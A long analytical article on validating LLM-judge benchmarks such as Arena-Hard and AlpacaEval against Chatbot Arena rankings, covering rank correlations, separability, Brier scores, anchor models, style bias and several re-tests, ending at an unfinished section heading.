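Pearson correlations were consistently about 0.2 higher than Kendall's taus for the same pair of benchmarks, mostly because the two coefficients are on different scales. When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) · arcsin(r), so a Pearson correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a tau of 0.71. The corresponding Spearman correlation is 0.89. Comparing one benchmark's Spearman correlation with another's tau therefore makes the second benchmark seem to agree much less with its reference, even if the agreement is the same.

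This makes fixed thresholds for "high" agreement hard to interpret. Perlitz and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues (2021) applied a threshold of 0.8 to both rank and score correlations, while Sun and colleagues (2023) used 0.7 for rank correlation. Under the normal formula, a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.89, so the lower threshold can be the stricter one.

They make four recommendations:

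- Combine all the benchmarks suited to the purpose into one reference by averaging the models' win rates, instead of picking one or two.
- Use at least ten models, preferably more, and choose them at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, for instance on 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Judge a correlation against the correlations that other benchmarks have with the same reference. A benchmark counts as agreeing if its result is no more than one standard deviation below their average.

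The team tested this advice by measuring how much the results varied under different choices. With arbitrary choices, the standard deviation was 0.31. An aggregate reference reduced it to 0.23, as did a better choice of metric, while a better choice of models reduced it to 0.20. All three together reduced it by about 67%, to 0.10. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, also mentions over 40 benchmarks but gives no new figures for these results.

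A smaller spread means that two researchers who follow the advice will get similar answers, but those answers may not address the question they care about. Someone who wants to know whether a benchmark tracks human votes needs human votes as the reference, and averaging the Arena with MMLU and other automatic tests would make the result steadier but less relevant. Random sampling stops an author from picking a convenient set of models, but it also restores the wide range of ability that makes correlations high. The third recommendation is therefore the most useful one here, because following it shows separately how well a benchmark ranks models of similar ability.

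Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *Benchmark^2* (2026) rates a benchmark by its average tau with the other benchmarks in its field, so the result does not depend on a single reference. But it labels values above 0.7 "high", 0.4 to 0.7 "moderate" and anything lower "low", regardless of the range of models compared.

Low agreement can also mean either that a benchmark measures something different from its reference or that its scores are too noisy to reproduce even their own order. Perlitz and colleagues note that unreliability limits how high agreement can be, because if a benchmark cannot reliably tell its top three models apart, there is no reason to expect it to match another benchmark's top three. A rank correlation cannot distinguish the two explanations, since ranks have no margin of error and a lead of 20 points counts as one place, just as a lead of 0.1 does.

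### Separability

The Arena-Hard paper proposes three measures that, unlike rank correlation, use the margin of error. The simplest is separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. LMSYS gave Claude 3 Haiku 41.5% on Arena-Hard (interval 38.7% to 44.0%) and Llama 3 70B 41.1% (38.6% to 43.5%), so the benchmark ranks Haiku higher but doesn't separate the two. It does separate Mistral Medium, at 31.9%, from Mistral Next, at 27.4%, although their intervals nearly overlap.

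Separability shows whether a ranking would hold on a new sample of similar prompts, which Spearman correlation cannot show. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of around 90%, but it separated only 43 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models (22.6%), so most of its ordering was within the margin of error. Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs.

Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, while an ordinary significance test requires about two. The overlap test also does not account for every model answering the same prompts, which means an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Some pairs of models whose intervals overlap are therefore distinguishable.

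A larger problem is that, without human votes, a benchmark that ranked models by answer length could have excellent separability. Li and colleagues' experiments with other judges nearly demonstrate this. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the benchmark separated 81.6% of the pairs, not far below the 87.4% with GPT-4 Turbo, but the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 70.5% with the Arena. Adding prompts also narrows the intervals and raises separability, whatever the prompts measure.

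### Agreement with confidence

The second measure, unlike the first, uses the human ranking. Each pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark confidently ranks them in the same order as the Arena, −1 if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it does not confidently separate them. The result is the average over pairs.

When the Arena cannot separate a pair, the definition published by Li and colleagues also scores it 0, while the one published by LMSYS leaves it out of the average. The reported numbers fit only LMSYS's definition. The Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs, so no benchmark could score above 85.8% under the paper's definition, but the paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard.

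This measure equals Kendall's tau when both rankings separate every pair, but otherwise it treats doubtful pairs as undecided. In the earlier example of reversed neighbours, suppose that the Arena separates every pair. If the benchmark also separates every pair, its agreement is 0.895. If its intervals overlap only for the ten pairs it reverses, those pairs earn no points but incur no penalty, and its agreement is 180/190, or 0.947. Spearman's correlation is 0.985 in both cases, although a reader of the second benchmark would know not to trust the order of those ten pairs.

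The measure can give the same score to a benchmark that leaves some pairs undecided and one that gets some wrong. Out of 100 pairs, a benchmark with 90 correct and ten undecided scores 0.90, and so does one with 95 correct and five confidently reversed. A developer who would rather run another test than ship the worse model should prefer the benchmark with ten undecided pairs.

MT-Bench's agreement with the Arena is 26.1% in LMSYS's table and 26.6% in Li and colleagues' table. (The text of both gives 22.6%, which is its separability.) MT-Bench separated only 43 pairs and the Arena separated 163, so its agreement could not have exceeded 43/163, or about 26%. It therefore made almost no confident errors. Its score is low because it had only 160 marks per model, and more questions of the same kind would probably have raised it. Both sources instead attribute the gap between this score and MT-Bench's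 Spearman correlation of around 90% to Spearman's failure to account for variance.

Leaving out pairs of models that the Arena cannot separate is fair to the benchmark, since there is no firm answer to compare it with. But this also removes the closest contests, so high agreement, like a high correlation, may be weak evidence of how well the benchmark ranks closely matched models.

### The Brier score

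LMSYS argued that developers use a benchmark as a forecast: they want to know how likely it is that one model will beat another in the Arena's ranking. The third measure scores it as one. The program resamples the benchmark's results to estimate the probability P that model A ranks below model B. The outcome O is 1 if A does rank below B on the Arena and 0 if it doesn't. Over N pairs, the average squared error is:

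Brier score = (1/N) · Σ(P − O)²

A correct forecast adds 0.01 to the sum at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%. A wrong forecast adds 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Giving every pair a probability of 50% produces a score of 0.25.

In the reversed-neighbours example, suppose the benchmark is 99% confident about the 180 pairs it orders correctly. If it is also 99% confident about the ten pairs it gets wrong, its Brier score is 0.052. If it is only 60% confident about those ten, the score is 0.019. The ranking and the Spearman correlation are the same in both cases. Separability would favour the first case, because the benchmark clearly separates every pair.

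The measures also give conflicting results on real benchmarks. The results below all come from Li and colleagues and use the same 20 models and the English Arena ranking of 13 April 2024.

| Benchmark and judge | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Spearman | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
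| Arena-Hard, both of these judges | 89.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 82.5% | 91.9% | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 89.9% | 0.09 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has a better Spearman correlation and Brier score than GPT-4 Turbo, but lower agreement with confidence. AlpacaEval has much higher agreement with confidence than MT-Bench, but a worse Brier score. LMSYS's plot of the forecasts helps explain why. MT-Bench was underconfident, with many correct forecasts made at middling probabilities, while AlpacaEval was confident and wrong on more pairs, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. The choice between the two benchmarks depends on whether a user would rather have no answer or a wrong one.

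The Brier score is based on P, the probability that one model ranks above the other, so it does not measure how much better one model is, although Li and colleagues describe it as reflecting the size of the difference. With enough prompts, P approaches 100% even if the gap is too small for any user to notice. The score also treats the Arena's order as certain for every pair, including the 27 pairs that the Arena could not separate, where the recorded order may be due to chance in sampling.

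Adding a few very weak models to the sample improves all three measures. It creates many pairs that almost any benchmark can separate and order correctly, which raises separability and agreement and lowers the Brier score. The Brier score averages squared errors over pairs, and a pair forecast correctly with 99% confidence has a squared error of only 0.0001. A developer choosing between two similar models would learn more from the same measures calculated only on closely ranked models.

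## What happened when the correlations were measured again

When other researchers repeated the comparison with newer models, length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena dropped from 0.98 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Arena-Hard's correlation with the ordinary Arena ranking barely changed. But almost every judge gets much worse when the models are close in Arena score, and in a 2026 test of Arena-Hard 2.0, five open-weight judges put between a quarter and a third of the model pairs in the wrong order.

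### Twenty-three models in April 2025

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares several benchmarks with the Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025. The 23 models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash, tenth on the Arena, to Tülu 2 70B, 119th. An appendix repeats the test against the ranking without style control. The table compares the paper's Spearman correlations with those the benchmarks' designers first reported.

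| Benchmark | First reported | April 2025, ordinary ranking | April 2025, style-controlled ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard with style control | 0.986 | 0.857 | 0.882 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.94 | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.746 |

MixEval mostly checks answers against known solutions instead of relying on a judge's preferences. Its correlation was 0.816 with the style-controlled ranking and 0.727 with the ordinary one.

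Liu and colleagues write that every benchmark did worse than at its release, probably because the newer models are stronger and so harder to rank. Whether that is true of Arena-Hard depends on which release figure you use. Its correlation with the ordinary English ranking was 0.932 at release, and its correlation with the ordinary ranking a year later, with mostly different models, was 0.936. The closest equivalent to the 98.6% reported at release is much lower, at 0.882, but the 2024 test used only votes on hard prompts, and Liu and colleagues do not mention doing the same.

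In 2025, length control slightly lowered AlpacaEval's correlation with both rankings, and style control did the same for Arena-Hard. These differences are small for 23 models, but the gain from 0.94 to 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported for length control, which was already statistically doubtful, did not reappear.

The rough formula for confidence intervals gives 0.78 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.905, which is consistent with no change. For length-controlled AlpacaEval's 0.746, it gives 0.47 to 0.89, so a different sample of models is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.98.

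The switch to a style-controlled reference explains little of that drop, since AlpacaEval's correlation with the ordinary ranking was only 0.815. Choosing the best of three length corrections, which gave the 0.98, also explains little of it, since the other two reached at least 0.95.

The published scores allow a rough check of the explanation that stronger models are harder to rank. Among the 12 models highest on the Arena, the Spearman correlation is about 0.62 for Arena-Hard and 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Among the other 11, the correlations are about 0.89 and 0.71. Both benchmarks did worse on the stronger half, which fits the explanation, but each half has so few models that the difference could be due to chance.

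Even if the explanation is right, voters still saw differences between the strong models. Nine of the 23 models had length-controlled win rates between 44.9% and 49.2% on AlpacaEval, a spread not much larger than the sampling error on 805 prompts. The same nine ranked from 15th to 74th on the Arena and scored from 40.5% to 80.3% on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval also put Llama 3.1 405B, fifth of the 23 on the Arena, below Gemma 2 9B, which was 16th. Voters and Arena-Hard both separated these models, so AlpacaEval probably failed to because its prompts are easier.

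Liu and colleagues ran the comparison to promote their own benchmark, AlignEval, which scores a model on how well it judges other models' answers. That is a reason for caution, but both versions of AlignEval correlated less closely with the style-controlled ranking (0.856 and 0.885) than Arena-Hard did.

### Nine models are too few

An earlier re-test also came from a team proposing a replacement. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one LLM writes the questions, two others debate each question over three rounds, and a committee of five LLM judges discusses the debate and votes on the winner. They reported that, on nine models, Auto-Arena had a Spearman correlation of 91.67% with the English Arena ranking, compared with 85.71% for Arena-Hard, 82.86% for MT-Bench and 82.14% for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

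The last three figures cannot come from nine models unless some were tied. Without ties, a Spearman correlation for nine models is always a multiple of 1/60, and none of the three figures matches one. AlpacaEval's figure fits seven models, MT-Bench's fits six and Arena-Hard's fits seven or eight, perhaps because the benchmarks had no published scores for the rest. Auto-Arena's 91.67% fits nine. The table therefore probably compares the four benchmarks on four different but overlapping sets of models.

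If AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both had seven models, the gap between their correlations is the smallest the formula allows. The confidence interval for 85.71% on seven models runs from about 27% to 98%, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues also removed the debates from their own system, which lowered its correlation to 86.67%, and took this as proof that the debates work. With nine models, that drop is three times the smallest possible change.

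They then added six newer models. Auto-Arena's correlation hardly changed (92.14%), MT-Bench's rose to 88.73%, AlpacaEval's fell to 76.32% and Arena-Hard's fell to 45.36%. If correct, the Arena-Hard figure would seriously undermine that benchmark, but they do not comment on it in their discussion of the results. It is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' later finding that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.905 across 23 models, which included all six of the added ones. I would not rely on the 45.36% figure without seeing the underlying scores.

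### Changing one part of the benchmark at a time

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in both their prompts and their type of verdict, so a higher correlation for Arena-Hard doesn't show which difference caused it. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts, judge, type of verdict and method of aggregation separately. It used 18 models, 12 judges and the Arena scores of 30 July 2024. Two of its authors also worked on the 23-model re-test.

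Each judge gave three types of verdict: a score from 0 to 9 for a single answer, a binary choice between two answers, and Arena-Hard's five-way choice. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the Arena for four of the judges. The comparisons cover every pair of models and are aggregated with a Bradley-Terry model. The last column uses each model's average score.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts, binary | Arena-Hard prompts, binary | Arena-Hard prompts, five-way | Arena-Hard prompts, scores |
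|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.686 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.525 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.674 |

Arena-Hard's prompts produced higher correlations than AlpacaEval's with all four judges when the verdicts were binary. The results contain exceptions to Gao and colleagues' claim that Arena-Hard's prompts always do better. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored single answers and the team converted the scores to wins and losses, the correlation was 0.884 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.721 on Arena-Hard's.

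The choice of judge affected the correlations most. With binary verdicts on Arena-Hard's prompts, they ranged from 0.944 for GPT-4o down to 0.276 for an early version of Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama 2 7B's ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the Arena's. Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, did about as well as the two best OpenAI models, but only when it gave binary verdicts.

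The five-way verdict generally did worse than the binary one, especially with weaker judges, which may handle the more complicated instructions poorly. In the set-up closest to Arena-Hard's own, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and GPT-4-0314 as anchor, the five-way verdict reached 0.889 and the binary verdict 0.928. Liu and colleagues later found, similarly, that a GPT-4o judge that gave only a binary verdict, without writing its own answer first, reached 0.911 on Arena-Hard's prompts for about $2 per model, compared with 0.905 and $20 for the standard procedure.

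The simplest method, averaging GPT-4o's scores for single answers, produced the best result in the study. The same method failed with weaker judges because they gave nearly every answer the same score. On AlpacaEval's prompts, averaging Llama 3.1 70B's scores produced a correlation of 0.560. Using the same scores to count how often one model beat another on a prompt, however small the margin, raised the correlation to 0.884.

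The aggregation method mattered little when the judge compared every pair of models. With binary verdicts, Bradley-Terry strengths and plain win rates ranked the models in the same order. But comparing every pair of 18 models on 500 prompts takes 153,000 verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring each answer once takes only 9,000. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of verdicts, using more prompts worked better than comparing more pairs on each prompt.

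With only 18 models, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. The study shows that a weak judge can ruin a benchmark, but it can't establish whether GPT-4o is a better judge than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Models with similar Arena scores

All of these correlations include easy pairs, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna-33B. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated Kendall's tau on close pairs only. They set a threshold u and kept a pair of models if it met two conditions:

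- The two Arena scores differ by no more than u points.
- The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores do not overlap, so the Arena separates the two models.

If the benchmark orders C of the remaining pairs as the Arena does and D the opposite way, with no ties, the restricted tau is:

τ_u = (C − D) / (C + D)

As u got smaller, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge and method. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 0.25 for pairs up to about 40 Arena points apart. When GPT-4o gave binary verdicts, tau over all pairs was 0.75. If the fall started from there, tau dropped to 0.50, and the share of pairs in the wrong order doubled from one in eight to one in four.

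A 40-point gap, which separated Qwen1.5 72B from GPT-4-0314, is not tiny. At that gap, voters prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of battles. The first fifteen models on the November 2026 leaderboard all fit within 34 points. Results at the smallest thresholds are weaker evidence, because 18 models make only 153 pairs and the strictest setting kept about eight of them (5%).

BenchBench also found lower agreement among neighbouring models, but noisy scores may have partly caused that. Noise in the Arena scores is not a good explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues found, because they removed the pairs that the Arena could not separate. The judges were failing to reproduce differences that the votes had established.

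### Accurate verdicts can produce a wrong ranking

Someone building a benchmark needs to choose a judge, and it seems natural to pick the one that agrees with people most often on single pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues tested whether this works by ranking their judges in three ways:

- by how well the judge's ranking of models correlated with the Arena's
- by how often the judge agreed with human verdicts on single pairs, using data from AlpacaFarm, MT-Bench and LLMBar
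- by how well the judge's ranking of AlpacaFarm's 22 models matched a ranking computed from the human verdicts in the same dataset

The first and third methods gave very similar orders of judges, even though they used different prompts and models. The AlpacaFarm versions of the second and third methods used the same answers and human verdicts but gave substantially different orders. So the aggregation into a ranking affected which judges looked best more than the choice of dataset did.

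Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, while errors in favour of one model add up. If people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, a judge that gets only 15% of verdicts wrong will rank B first if every mistake favours B. A judge that gets 30% wrong at random prefers A on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so it still ranks A first.

The careless judge also causes a problem, because it shrinks A's lead from 20 percentage points to 8, and the benchmark then needs many more prompts to detect the lead. An ideal judge is both accurate and unbiased, but instance-level agreement measures only accuracy.

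Single-pair tests that use answers written to fool the judge were especially poor at identifying judges that rank models well. LLMBar has one set of these answers and another of ordinary answers from real models. The judges' ranking on the ordinary answers was closer to their ranking by how well they rank models. Resisting tricks is a different skill from ranking ordinary chat models, though it may still be worth measuring.

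### A strong anchor wastes comparisons

When Gao and colleagues tried each of their 18 models as the anchor, most of the strong judges agreed less with the Arena when the anchor was stronger. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied this in detail by having five judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 recent models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then worked out the ranking each judge would have produced with each model as the only anchor, and compared these rankings with the Arena scores of 11 September 2025.

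The table shows Kendall's tau with the Arena. The best anchor differs from judge to judge.

| Judge | All pairs, no anchor | Average anchor | Best anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

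OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst anchor with all five judges. With GPT-OSS 20B as judge, replacing an average anchor with o3 cut tau from 0.413 to 0.200, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 29% to 40%. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. These figures come from the paper's summary, whose values for the best and worst anchors differ slightly from the anchor-by-anchor lists used in the table.

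The correlations for the best anchors are too optimistic. They are higher than the correlations from comparing all pairs, which makes little sense when using an anchor is a shortcut for that comparison. This is probably because they were picked as the best of 22 results after the results were known. A developer who chooses an anchor in advance should expect a correlation closer to the average.

An anchor comparison helps to rank two models only if they get different verdicts. If o3 beats both model A and model B on a coding problem, the prompt lowers both scores equally. A very weak anchor causes the same problem because both models beat it. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, only 45% of the comparisons were informative in this sense when o3 was the anchor. The highest figure was 61%, for o3-mini, which is probably the official anchor of Arena-Hard 2.0.

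Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the weakest models make poor anchors as well. The evidence is clearer when the reference is the judge's own ranking from all pairs. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models, a mid-table anchor such as Mixtral 8x22B reproduced that ranking almost exactly (a tau of 0.964), while the very weak Falcon 40B gave a tau of 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model that AlpacaEval uses as its anchor, gave only 0.782. When the reference is the Arena, the evidence is mixed. With Llama 4 Maverick, the paper's example of a weak anchor, agreement with the Arena was below average for two judges and above average for the other three.

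The low correlations in the first column of the table are more worrying than the effect of the anchor. Even without an anchor, tau was between 0.33 and 0.51, so the judges ordered between a quarter and a third of the pairs differently from the voters. In 2024, the original Arena-Hard ordered one pair in ten differently. These results don't cover the official version of Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses other judges. The 22 models were also all recent, with none of the very weak ones that make a ranking easy. Still, people now want to rank models like these, and four of the five judges were among the strongest open-weight models available.

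### Comparing versions of one model

Gao and colleagues note that developers widely use these benchmarks to compare versions of one model fine-tuned from the same starting point, usually called checkpoints. Checkpoints like these are closer together than almost any two models on the Arena's public leaderboard, so the fall in agreement among close pairs is the most relevant result for the people who rely on the benchmarks most.

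None of the four studies tested checkpoints directly. The closest comparison in Liu and colleagues' data is between successive releases of open models at the same size: Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 at 70 billion parameters, Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 at 72 billion, and Llama 3 and 3.1 at 8 billion. Of the seven pairs within these series, Arena-Hard ordered six as the style-controlled Arena did, and length-controlled AlpacaEval ordered four. AlpacaEval put Llama 3 70B above Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, and Qwen 2 above Qwen 2.5, although Qwen 2.5 was 22 places higher on the Arena. Seven pairs is a very small sample, and these releases were months apart, so two checkpoints from the same week would be harder to order.

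Two checkpoints might be easier to compare in one respect, because their answers are often similar in style. A judge's bias toward long answers or bullet points may then affect both scores equally and cancel out. But if training changes the style, as training on preference data often does, the score may rise because the answers have become longer. A developer couldn't tell this from the score alone.

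The number of prompts is another limit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the better model wins on 55% of the informative prompts, the test needs 617 informative prompts. That requires about 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3 as the anchor, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750. If the better model wins on 60%, 251 prompts are enough with the best anchor and 341 with o3. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for the 55% case to about 930 prompts, which is still more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has.

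A developer with two checkpoints can avoid part of this problem by dropping the anchor and having the judge compare their answers directly. Three checkpoints make three pairs, so comparing them all takes no more comparisons than comparing each with an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor only for ranking four or more models, and they recommend choosing a mid-ranked one. For a long training run, that could be a checkpoint from halfway through. Direct comparison makes better use of the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't make the judge agree with people. Adding prompts would only establish more firmly which checkpoint the judge prefers.

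## Reasons for agreement other than measuring answer quality

A benchmark can rank models much as Chatbot Arena does without measuring the quality of their answers. IFEval, for example, uses a program instead of a judge, and the program checks only whether each answer obeys instructions about its form, such as a minimum word count. In the re-test on 23 models, IFEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.919 with Chatbot Arena's, slightly above Arena-Hard's 0.905.

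Stronger models do better on almost every test, which can explain much of the agreement when the models vary widely in strength. It explains less when the models are similar in strength. The judge and the voters may then agree because both reward length, formatting or tone, and a correlation with the Arena cannot reveal a bias they share. Arena-Hard also takes its prompts from the Arena, but this probably explains little of the published correlation.

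### General capability

Liu and colleagues included IFEval in their re-test as a comparison for the LLM-judge benchmarks. It has 541 prompts and no judge fees. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena was 0.919 under the looser of its two grading rules and 0.880 under the strict one. Either IFEval or Arena-Hard could come out ahead depending on the rule, but gaps this small mean little with 23 models. IFEval therefore matched Arena-Hard without comparing the quality of any two answers.

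AlignEval, Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, is an even odder case because the tested model only judges other models' answers. One version scores the model on its agreement with GPT-4o's choices and the other on its agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, yet both correlated with the Arena at above 0.85.

Tests of different skills likely rank models similarly because a larger, better-trained model usually follows instructions more reliably, knows more, writes better and judges better. If the models in a sample differ enough in general capability, a test of any one of these skills will put them in roughly the same order as human voters did.

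### Discriminant validity

A test has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other things than with measures of the thing it is meant to test. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the idea in 1959. Suppose a new arithmetic test has a correlation of 0.8 with both an established arithmetic test and a vocabulary test. The new test may only measure how well children do at school, and we could not learn this from its correlation with the established arithmetic test alone, however high it was.

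The published scores of the 23 models allow a rough version of this check. Arena-Hard's correlation is 0.905 with the Arena and about 0.83 with IFEval. A test of human preference should correlate more strongly with the Arena than with IFEval, as Arena-Hard does, but the difference is small for so few models.

A single general ability could produce all of these correlations. If each ranking reflects that ability plus its own independent noise, the correlation between any two rankings A and B is:

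r(A, B) = r(A, ability) × r(B, ability)

Suppose Arena-Hard and IFEval each correlate at 0.91 with general ability, and the Arena correlates at 0.99. The formula then gives 0.90 between each test and the Arena and 0.83 between the two tests, which almost exactly matches the scores. (In the per-model scores, IFEval's correlation with the Arena is 0.90 instead of 0.919, perhaps because that table uses another version of the grading.) Three correlations can often be fitted this way, so the fit doesn't prove that the rankings share only general ability. But Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.905 with the Arena is what we would expect even if they shared nothing else.

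One reply is that the judge adds information that IFEval lacks. When Liu and colleagues averaged Arena-Hard's ranking with IFEval's, the correlation with the Arena rose to 0.946, higher than for either test alone. Length-controlled AlpacaEval added almost nothing when combined with IFEval, giving a correlation of 0.925. The gain from Arena-Hard is real on these models, but averaging two noisy measures of the same general ability would also improve the ranking.

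Comparing models that are closer in ability gives better evidence. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared eight top-performing models on Arena-Hard, the Arena and two benchmarks with answer keys (Stanford's HELM and Abacus AI's LiveBench). The table shows the Pearson correlations.

| | HELM | LiveBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.94 | | |
| Arena-Hard | 0.40 | 0.51 | |
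| Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Arena-Hard correlates much more strongly with the voters' rankings than with the rankings based on answer keys, as discriminant validity requires. If one general ability explained all the correlations in the table, Arena-Hard's weak correlations with HELM and LiveBench would imply a correlation of only about 0.3 with the Arena, but the observed correlation is 0.81.

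With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.25 to 0.96 for the 0.81 and from below zero to 0.86 for the 0.40. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show what the judge and the voters have in common. Both compare two pieces of writing, which an answer key does not do. Both may be picking the more useful answer, or both may favor the same kind of prose.

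### Shared taste in style

Length and formatting affect Arena votes, so the organisers introduced style control. Feuer and colleagues tested whether LLM judges have similar preferences.

One study rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge scored five criteria separately and also gave an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different further training. The table shows how closely each criterion's score matched the overall score across models, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

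| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style the most weight. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the judge gave all six scores together, and a favorable overall assessment of an answer may have raised its style score.

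Their second experiment avoids that problem by changing the answers. The team made several versions of the highest-scoring model's answers, each with one kind of fault, and ran the judge on each version. They made the "wrong" version by hand, reversing one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini wrote the other versions, with instructions to keep every factual claim.

| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
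|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Shortening the answers lowered the score almost five times as much as making them wrong. GPT-4 had the same weakness on the bond question.

The faults differed in size, though. The sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact, and extreme compression may have made some answers hard to follow. The team also used GPT-4o mini as the judge in this experiment to save money, and a stronger judge might catch more of the errors. Most importantly, nobody asked people to vote on the altered answers, so we don't know whether Arena voters would have penalised the same faults as this one judge.

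The same bias can affect training. Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B and trained each further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their Arena-Hard scores rose by 4.6 to 22.8 points, with the largest gain from 18.0 to 40.8. All three models scored 1.0 to 1.8 points lower on tests of world knowledge, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have concluded that the training had greatly improved the models.

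Feuer and colleagues report in their abstract that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. This seems to contradict the IFEval result, but the two studies compared different kinds of models. The 23 models in the re-test ranged from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences in general capability could make scores on all the tests correlate. Feuer and colleagues mostly compared models of one size built from the same base, where that common cause is much weaker. Developers who use Arena-Hard to choose between versions of one model are also comparing models this similar.

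There is less evidence on confident tone. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a paper on using LLM judges to assess investment reasoning, summarises earlier research as showing that judges reward longer and more confident text whether or not the reasoning is sound. Researchers have also shown that empty answers can win on LLM-judge benchmarks.

### What happens when style is removed

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that the correlation between Arena-Hard and the Arena on hard prompts rose from 96.7% to 98.6% after they controlled for length and formatting in both the human votes and the judge's verdicts. If a shared taste for these features had produced the agreement, controlling for them should have lowered the correlation.

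In a test of whether style alone could raise a model's score, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. Style control removed this advantage, and the detailed version then scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

The 2025 re-test compared Arena-Hard with an Arena ranking that used style control. The correlation was 0.905 for Arena-Hard's ordinary scores and 0.882 for its style-controlled scores, so the rankings still agreed closely when both controlled for style. These results make it unlikely that length and formatting explain most of the agreement.

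Style control doesn't rule out other tastes that voters and the judge share. The correction that Li and colleagues used adjusts for an answer's length and its density of headers, bold text and lists, but not for politeness, confidence or plausible mistakes. If voters and the judge both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, that preference remains in both rankings after style control.

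### Whether judges separate one quality from another

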